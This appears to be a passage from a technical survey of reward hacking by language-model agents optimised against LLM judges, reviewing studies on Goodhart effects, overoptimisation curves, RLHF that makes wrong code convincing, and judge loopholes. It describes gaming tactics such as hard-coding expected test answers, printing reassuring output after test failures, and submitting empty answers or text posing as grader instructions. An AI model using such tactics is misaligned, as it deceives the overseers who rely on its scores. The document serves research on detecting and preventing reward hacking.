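They prove (Proposition 1) that the agent never puts more effort than the designers would want into a dimension the evaluation misses, and puts in strictly less if every dimension receives some effort. Total true quality ends up below the best the budget allows. The proof uses the ratio of effective to true weight, which is 1 − λ for every dimension the evaluation misses and higher for every dimension it covers, so effort shifts towards the covered ones.

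In this example, the date fix has two equally valuable dimensions, its behaviour on dates the judge checks and its behaviour on dates the judge does not check. Both true weights are 1, the reward weight on the checked dates is 1, and λ is 0.5, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With 10 units of effort and square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the agent puts 8 units into the checked dates and 2 into the others. The designers would have preferred 5 units on each, which would have given a true quality of 4.47 instead of 4.24.

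Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, and they propose calculating it before deployment. A developer would list the dimensions of quality, ask experts how much each is worth, and estimate the judge's weights by altering outputs and seeing how the score changes. Moon and colleagues measured a judge's response in much this way by planting comments. Clear presentation would stand out, because if it has a true weight of 0.1 and a reward weight of 1, its index is 5.5 when λ is 0.5, while code that the judge weights correctly has an index of 1.

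A developer should use the index to compare dimensions with each other. Wang and Huang also treat an index of 1 as a threshold, with over-investment above it and under-investment below, but that reading fails in simple cases. If the reward weight on the checked dates were 0.8, the dates' index would be 0.9, which would indicate under-investment. Yet the agent would put 7.6 units of effort into them, well above the ideal 5, because the other dimension's index is even lower.

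A fifth axiom extends the argument to agents with many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools, because one tool's output may be a poor input for the next. If 20% of all pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 dimensions and one with 50 tools has at least 295. A developer who can run only one check per tool would cover 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 17% with 50. These figures count all dimensions equally, though many of the interactions may matter very little.

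### How well the premises hold

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof is sound for agents that spread their effort over every dimension, but the claim that reward hacking is inevitable depends on the paper's axioms, and the paper reports no experiments.

The axiom about coverage matters most for LLM judges, which usually return a single number. That number can still depend on every dimension, just as a total exam mark depends on every question. If a judge's score always equalled the designers' valuation, the agent would gain nothing by shifting effort between dimensions. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that one score can steer the agent in only one direction, but if that direction is the right one, the designers don't need to control the others. The proposition applies when a judge ignores something the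 designers value. Real judges do, since a diff does not show which copy of a function the rest of the program uses, but this depends on the particular judge and its inputs.

The result also weakens when the agent should concentrate on one thing. If a task is so urgent that the ideal plan puts the whole budget into passing a test the judge sees, the agent can follow that plan and lose nothing. Wang and Huang say that all-or-nothing cases strengthen their conclusions, but in this one the distortion disappears.

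Another objection is that writing correct code can be easier than faking the evidence. If someone else runs the tests on dates the agent has never seen, writing the leap-year rule correctly may be the easiest way to get good results, because the rule takes about one line and faking success would mean predicting the dates. But if the agent can read the tests, returning the expected answer for each one may be easier than fixing the bug, especially when the bug is difficult.

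Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can reward real improvement. Their evaluator sees only features that result from an agent's actions. In one of their examples, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark and has to choose how much each counts. Studying raises both marks, while cheating on the test or copying homework from the internet raises only one.

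The same reasoning applies to the date bug. Suppose the judge sees two features, the results of a known set of tests and the quality of the explanation. One unit of effort on a real fix raises each feature by 1. The same effort raises only the test results by 1.5 if spent on hard-coding the expected answers, or only the explanation by 1.5 if spent on polishing it. If the score counts only the tests, hard-coding earns 1.5 points and the real fix earns 1. If the score is the sum of both features, the real fix earns 2 points and each trick still earns 1.5. Adding the explanation to the score therefore makes the real fix the best strategy, even though the agent can game the explanation too.

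Now suppose each trick raises its feature by 3 per unit of effort. Half a unit of each raises both features by 1.5, while a full unit of real work raises them by only 1. Any score that increases with the features will then be higher for the tricks, so changing the weights can't help and the developer needs new evidence. Kleinberg and Raghavan's central result is that an evaluator can induce the desired effort exactly when the agent cannot improve the features by redirecting that effort to other actions. If any scoring rule can induce it, a weighted sum of the features can.

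The result shows that an imperfect judge can still reward correct code, but the developer must know which actions the agent can take and how each affects the evidence. A coding agent may find tricks that nobody listed. Even with full information, a suitable rule can be hard to compute, as *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) shows for a related model. Kleinberg and Raghavan also doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, since people can learn about a rule from its decisions. An optimiser receives thousands of scores from the judge, so hiding the judge's instructions would probably not protect the score for long.

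A larger budget does not remove the problem either. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, who extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to LLMs, prove that more effort increases what an agent produces but does not change which mixes of work a reward can induce. In the square-root example, half the effort goes to presentation at every budget.

Some movement towards presentation is an improvement, because a developer reviewing a patch benefits from a clear summary. Suppose true quality in the ten-unit example were √c + ½√p. The ideal split would be 8 units on code and 2 on presentation, with a true quality of 3.54. An agent that put everything into code would reach only 3.16, and the 5 and 5 split that maximises the score would give 3.35. Optimising the score would still move too much effort to presentation, but the loss from the ideal would be about 5%, compared with 29% when presentation is worthless.

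Finally, the optimiser may never find the higher-scoring behaviour, a KL penalty may slow the move towards it, and developers often stop training early. The argument therefore predicts only the direction in which effort moves, and experiments are needed to measure how far.

### Programs that pass the evaluator's tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to raise the predicted rating. The researchers distinguished the reward used in training, the verdicts of human evaluators, and actual correctness, and asked whether training could raise the first two without raising the third.

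The programming experiment used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they observed how evaluators checked programs and based the training reward on that. Evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

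The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on this reward. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs from after training, although correctness had barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
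|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions about a story, reward model trained on that task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions about a story, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 for the earlier model's, and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student tried. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote.

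Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing all the tests. Correctness rose, the evaluators' confidence became better calibrated, and their false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. Because the training method was the same, this comparison suggests that the misleading programs came from the gap between the reward and correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

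The experiment fits the four premises, but its reward came only from tests, so no person or model read the programs during training. The model therefore learned to satisfy simple tests rather than to write persuasive text for a reader, and people were misled because they relied on simple tests too. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by eye. This must have been a side effect, since the reward never depended on readability.

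*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, accepts the results without question and presents them as a case in which a flawed reward makes a model switch abruptly to a new, persuasive style. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to extend the study from human to AI feedback, and noticed that their trained models answered about 98% of the story questions with the same letter, either A or B.

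The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them off after 482. This made 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, with none of the story. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

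This reversal is good evidence that effort goes to whichever way of raising the score is easier. When the model could not read the story, more effort could not make it right more often, so it could gain only by arguing better. When it could read the story, being right was an easy way to a higher score. But the critique goes too far when it attributes the original reward hacking entirely to missing information. When the researchers cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the small drop in accuracy in the original run probably also depended on the older model or its prompting.

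The evidence for the programming result is stronger. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. On the same page, the original researchers reply that many developers also shorten inputs and that human evaluators often lack time to read long sources. That may be true, but results from a setup where most questions have no findable answer are still weak evidence about training where the model can find correct answers.

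All the evaluators in the original study were people. An LLM judge might detect errors in tangled code that a student with ten minutes would miss. But unless it can run the program, it lacks the check these evaluators relied on most.

### Rewarding correctness, persuasion or both

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. One model, the prover, writes a solution, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier learned from solutions with known answers, which the developer of a coding agent often lacks. The researchers were studying legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right, and they trained provers on several rewards.

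| Reward | Correct answers | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | Highest | Fell sharply |
| Verifier's score only | Eventually below 20% | No clear change |
| Both combined | Between the starting model and the first reward | About the same as the starting model |

Rewarding only correctness moved effort away from presentation. The solutions grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at checking them. The reward did not cover legibility, so Wang and Huang's model would predict this decline.

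When the prover was rewarded for the verifier's score alone, it instead learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. This experiment comes closest to using an LLM judge's score as fitness. The researchers ended each round of training once accuracy had fallen below 20%, then trained a new verifier on samples from the whole round, including those that had fooled the previous verifier. Because of this stopping rule, the 20% figure does not show how far accuracy would fall in ordinary training, and the number of training steps before the collapse is more informative.

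That number generally grew from round to round and depended on the verifier. Verifiers with up to about a hundredth of the prover's computing power eventually withstood all 8,000 steps of an attack, and the larger ones needed fewer rounds of retraining. Larger verifiers also took the prover to a higher peak accuracy. So the score was useful guidance at first, and whether the prover found a way to exploit it depended on the quality of the judge and the length of training. Human contractors checked solutions from different rounds about equally well, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed.

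The combined reward prevented persuasion from replacing correctness. The researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, a solution with an above-average verifier score received that score as a reward if it was correct and as a penalty if it was incorrect. Any solution with a below-average score received −1. Among solutions rated above average, a more persuasive argument therefore raised the reward only if the answer was right. The sneaky role reversed the signs and supplied convincing wrong answers for training the next verifier. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more reliably.

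The prover trained for legibility as well as correctness never matched the accuracy of the one trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax, and suggest that it arises partly because the model has to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two jobs. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a second learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. In its experiments, also on grade-school mathematics, this improved legibility without reducing accuracy, although the improvement was only qualitative and the researchers left human studies to future work. With the jobs separated, effort spent on the explanation no longer reduces the effort available for solving the problem. For a coding agent, rewarding a better summary could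 not change the patch, but the translator would still need an incentive to report the patch's faults.

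## How true quality changes as the judge's score rises

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone, the prover's accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed. Experiments with reward models have produced the same rise and fall, and researchers have fitted formulas to it. But true quality can also never fall, or fall from the start, depending on which outputs the judge overrates and how likely the optimiser is to find them.

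### The four Goodhart effects

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four effects. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can occur when a developer optimises an agent that fixes the date bug.

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the score and true quality correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The patches with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky, so a patch that scores 9 is probably worth less than 9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the size of this effect for errors that are independent of quality. If quality and errors both follow normal distributions and the errors average zero, then

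expected quality = m + (s − m) × V / (V + E)

where s is the score, m is the average quality, V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the errors. If m is 5 and both variances are 4, a patch that scores 9 has an expected quality of 7, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 7.5. The scores are too generous, but a higher score still means better code. Regressional Goodhart of this kind can't make true quality fall.

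In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the score and quality were related. An agent that adds three tests to its patch has usually taken more care than one that adds none. More tests no longer indicate more care if the agent learns to add 60 near-identical tests that all check 1 March. *Embedded Agency* describes this effect as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply.

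Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Detailed explanations tend to accompany correct fixes because both come from finding the leap-year error. Telling the agent to write longer explanations will raise its score but won't help it find the error.

In adversarial Goodhart, the agent games the score deliberately. For example, it might work out that the judge sees only the last 50 lines of test output, and print 50 reassuring lines after the failures. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them. Selection can also favour an agent that prints the same 50 lines without planning to game the score, so you can't always tell from the output alone whether the gaming was deliberate.

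### Gao and colleagues' curves

Tracking true quality during optimisation takes a very large number of ratings, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. In the date example, the proxy corresponds to the LLM judge, and the gold model corresponds to the test nobody ran on new dates.

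As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and R is the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α increases the early gains, and a larger β makes losses overtake them sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

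For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25), which takes about 1,400 attempts per task. The gain would vanish at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion attempts. A developer with this judge would probably never see selection make the agent worse than it started, though going well past 1,400 attempts could lose part of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, so they had good evidence that it holds well beyond the range they first fitted.

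Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, mainly because β was smaller. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is evidence that more capable agents overoptimise no faster, but it is weak because the researchers tried only two sizes.

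Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so the same divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

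"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between early gains in the proxy and gold scores mostly to regressional Goodhart, and the later fall in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart. The regressional formula supports part of this explanation because it rules out a fall in the gold score, but the experiments did not isolate the other effects. The gold model is only a stand-in for what people want. If an answer fooled both models in the same way, the curve would count it as an improvement.

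### Later reward models and LLM judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, which the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation persisted, and may have worsened, when the researchers corrected for answer length. So removing one feature that a model can exploit doesn't necessarily delay the peak in quality.

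Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons available for training the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The square root comes from treating optimisation as a choice among random draws. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n outputs is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it costs a KL divergence of roughly log n. The number of comparisons sets a separate limit, because they provide information about only so many outputs. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no dependable gain and risks overoptimisation.

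The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √(log M). This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

These reward models learned from comparisons and output a number directly, but an LLM judge usually works from grading instructions, so M has no obvious value for it. None of these studies tracked true quality during optimisation against such a judge, and the evidence about the shape of its curve is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models, which write a critique before scoring, typically beat number-only models built on the same base model at choosing among reasoning attempts. This advantage might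 move the peak further out. But they also report that a reward model's accuracy on a test set may not match its results in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't infer where the peak is from accuracy. The nearest direct measurements come from training against rubrics, discussed in "When the judge scores against a rubric".

### Why true quality does not always rise and then fall

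Adding two points to every score changes neither GRPO's advantages nor which patch best-of-n chooses. Under best-of-n, an error of any size can lower true quality only if it changes the ranking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns that best-of-n can produce. The patterns differ in how true quality changes with the judge's score among the agent's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring outputs.

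| Lowest-scoring outputs: as the score rises, true quality | Highest-scoring outputs: as the score rises, true quality | As n grows, average true quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises throughout |
| Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Falls | Falls | Falls throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues also argue that the curve can turn only once, but this is not true of every judge. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of an agent's patches are broken and the next 40% are correct. The next 9.9% are broken but have excellent summaries, and the top 0.1% are correct. The highest-scoring of n patches is then correct 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 40 and 63% at n = 1,000. The four patterns are reliable when true quality changes direction at most once between the lowest-scoring patch and the highest. Otherwise, a developer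 who tests a few values of n can't safely predict the rest.

In one experiment, the proxy matched true quality on most of 60,000 answers but ranked the highest-scoring ones in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, true quality eventually fell as n, the number of outputs sampled, grew. Soft best-of-n reduced the damage by choosing less greedily. It draws one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a smaller λ gives lower-scoring outputs a better chance. With a well-chosen λ, true quality was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

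To choose λ, a developer needs true-quality ratings for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model. That works when the score being optimised comes from a cheaper source, but if it already comes from an LLM judge, the developer needs an independent measure, such as hidden tests.

### Very large errors and the KL penalty

The size of a judge's rare errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is only weak. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal among the highest scores.

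*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why a KL penalty fails when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. An optimiser can then raise the average score without limit by making a few vastly overrated outputs slightly more common. This barely changes the agent's behaviour, so the KL penalty stays small.

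Suppose a reward model with no upper limit overrates one output in a million by 10,000 points. If the optimiser makes such outputs a thousand times more common, they account for one output in 1,000. The average score rises by about 10 points, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. True quality hardly changes, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimisation brings no improvement over the starting model, however high the score.

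A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't make errors of this size. If ordinary patches score 5 and a one-in-a-million patch scores 10, the optimiser would have to make that patch 20% of all outputs to raise the average by one point, which would give a KL divergence of about 2.3. A bounded score therefore rules out the catastrophic case, but a weak penalty would still allow ordinary reward hacking. If the penalty were 0.1 points per unit of divergence, the optimiser would gain 1 point and lose only 0.23.

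Bounded scores can also hide how severe a failure is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge losses if a limit on the reward hid them. Similarly, a 10-point scale can understate the difference between a date bug that misprints a birthday and one that deletes customer records.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for text that would earn extreme scores from the larger model found nothing close to catastrophic. Under their theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended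 on quality, so that the features that inflated scores also made the answers worse.

Selecting for high scores can favour mediocre work even when the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad patches exactly, but scores middling ones sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. Middling patches are much more common than excellent ones, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling patches that the judge overrated. A developer who checked only the average error would miss this problem.

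### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weight training, selection and prompt rewriting using mathematics, published results and a small numerical example. It reports no new experiments with language models.

| | Weight training | Selection | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour it can favour | Can make very rare behaviour common | Only outputs the agent already produces | Whatever the instructions can bring out of the model |
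| Usual limit | Training steps, a KL penalty | Number of attempts | Length, number of edits |
| What lasts | New weights, which are hard to interpret | The judge and the selection procedure | Readable text that affects every later task |

Wahi defines the gap g as the average judge's score minus average true quality, with both on the same scale. The change in this gap during optimisation has an upper limit:

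change in g ≤ M√(KL/2)

Here M is the width of the range of the judge's errors, and KL is the divergence from the starting agent. If the judge's errors run from −2 to +3, M is 5. At a KL divergence of 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.5 points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 5 points, the full width of the error range, so it is uninformative. For best-of-n, the standard upper limit on the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 2 at about 20 attempts. The guarantee is therefore informative only for quite gentle optimisation.

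The limit also applies to prompt rewriting, but only if the developer measures how the agent's outputs change. Capping the number of edits is not enough, because one added line, such as "always state the root cause with confidence", could change nearly every summary, while a page of background might have almost no effect.

Distance from the starting agent can't rank the methods by risk, because it leaves out the direction of the change. Wahi gives an example with three equally common outputs. All three are worthless, but the judge scores one of them 1 and the others 0. Raising the share of a correctly scored output to 70% gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces the gap between score and quality from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the share of the overrated output from 33% to 40%, and lowering one of the others to match, gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the gap to 0.40.

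A second example has five possible outputs and a starting agent whose average true quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wahi optimises the agent against two faulty judges, using exact selection and simple mathematical substitutes for weight training and prompt rewriting.

| Method | True quality if the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs | True quality if the judge overrates the most common, worthless output |
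|---|---|---|
| Weight training (substitute) | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls below the starting level |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls below the starting level |
| Prompt rewriting (substitute) | 0.60 at the largest budget | 0.04 at the largest budget |

The restricted prompt method did best at the end with the first judge because it could not concentrate entirely on the rare outputs. This limit did not protect it from the second judge, whose error involved an output that was already common. These numbers don't measure how often real prompts or training runs go wrong, but they show that none of the methods is always safest.

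If method B can produce every behaviour that method A can, then B's largest possible gap is at least as large as A's. Before concluding from this that training weights is riskier than rewriting prompts, a developer would have to establish that the training method can reproduce everything the prompts can do. Even then, the training might never produce the worst behaviour. Published comparisons of prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning mostly measure how well each method searches on a particular task. Wahi warns against treating a widely cited 25-fold difference between reinforcement learning and methods that leave the weights alone as a general figure, because it comes from one example about social-media engagement. The section "When the optimiser rewrites prompts or the agent's own code" covers Wahi's observations of a prompt loop in production.

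### An error the agent makes once in 1,000 outputs

Best-of-n is simple enough that we can calculate how a rare judging error affects true quality. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct and the judge ranks correct patches above broken ones, with one exception. One in 1,000 outputs is a misleading patch, which is broken but has a summary so convincing that the judge ranks it above everything else. The chance that at least one of n attempts is a misleading patch is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The judge chooses a correct patch if none of the attempts is misleading and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

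| Attempts (n) | Chance of meeting the error | Limit on KL divergence | Chosen patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 76% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 | 37% |

This error alone makes true quality rise and then fall, with a peak at about 16 attempts. Between 16 and 1,000 attempts, the chance of meeting the error grows about 40-fold, because it is almost proportional to the number of attempts while it is small. The limit on KL divergence only roughly triples, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A developer who watched only the divergence would see a modest increase while selection went from nearly always right to mostly wrong.

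Checking the judge beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 200 of the agent's outputs has an 82% chance of containing no example of the error, in which case the judge would rank the sample perfectly.

The calculation also shows how rewriting the prompt can compound the effect of selection. If a rewritten prompt made the convincing broken patch appear once in 20 outputs instead of once in 1,000, the chance of meeting it in 16 attempts would rise from 1.6% to 56%. The divergence caused by selection would still be at most 1.8, because it is measured from the agent with the new prompt, not from the original agent. How often an agent makes an error before selection begins is one of the two parts of its exposure, defined in "Which of the judge's errors an agent exploits first".

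## Which of the judge's errors an agent exploits first

An agent trained against a judge with many known errors may exploit only one of them, or none. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a puzzling example from mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference answer, and a small LLM judge rechecked the answers that the program rejected. One judge was an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another was the same model fine-tuned on grading examples. Fine-tuning made it more accurate, raising the share of wrongly rejected answers that it recognised as correct from 49% to 62%.

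After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned judge's scores rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the reference judge (a stronger judge that measures quality but gives no reward), rated fewer and fewer of the answers correct. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. This didn't happen with the off-the-shelf judge, although it had the same weakness. When the researchers gave it different kinds of empty answers directly, it accepted several kinds more than a fifth of the time. They suggest that the model in training was too weak to find these errors, but that doesn't explain why it found the errors of the fine-tuned judge, which was more accurate.

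### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce an output only if the agent produces it and the judge rewards it. For each kind of bad output, they calculate

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the agent produces that kind of output before training starts, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure times the number of outputs in a training step is the expected number of rewarded outputs per step. Lyu and colleagues used 256 outputs per step, and the exposures below are on that scale.

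Suppose 2% of an agent's 256 outputs per step are bare claims to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of them. The agent can then expect 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewarded claims per step. If another 0.5% are explanations with no working, and the judge accepts 90% of those, it can expect only 1.2 rewarded explanations per step. A developer who tested the judge alone would worry more about the explanations, but the agent will collect rewards for bare claims almost three times as fast. In the main experiment, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92 rewarded outputs per step, which falls between the two.

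### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims to be correct and text posing as instructions to the grader. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, and the other, an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). None of these contains a solution, so accepting one is always an error. To measure false-positive rates, Lyu and colleagues gave each judge an example of each kind as the answer to 471 problems.

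The model almost never gave such answers on its own (19 of 174,760 outputs), so even a judge that accepted them all would have produced an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with empty ones and fine-tuned the model on the set. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these proportions across three versions of the model so that every kind appeared at each proportion. This varied the model's propensity to give each kind separately from the false-positive rate, which depends only on the judge.

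The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and used seven judges in total. Four judges each graded all three versions of the model on both hard and easy problems (24 runs). The other three each graded them on hard problems only (9 runs), and the last 3 runs used a model with no planted behaviour. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

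In all 12 runs where the agent exploited at least one pattern, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top | AUROC in the 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure here, probably because it rules out the many patterns that the judge hardly ever accepts. It is much worse at predicting which of the remaining patterns the agent will exploit first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the pattern exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. However, the 12 runs started from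 only three versions of the model, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

Ten further runs provide stronger evidence, because Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In six of them, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern ranked first by exposure and the other ranked first by either propensity or false-positive rate. In one pair, which closely resembled the invented example above, the model made bare claims in 2.1% of its outputs, and the judge accepted 61% of them. It gave unsupported explanations in 0.6% of its outputs, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The agent exploited the bare claims first, at step 60. The researchers had predicted step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

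In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure appeared first. It appeared within the predicted range, but always earlier than the central estimate. The higher exposure was more than twice the lower in every pair, so these runs don't show how well exposure predicts which pattern appears first when the two exposures are close.

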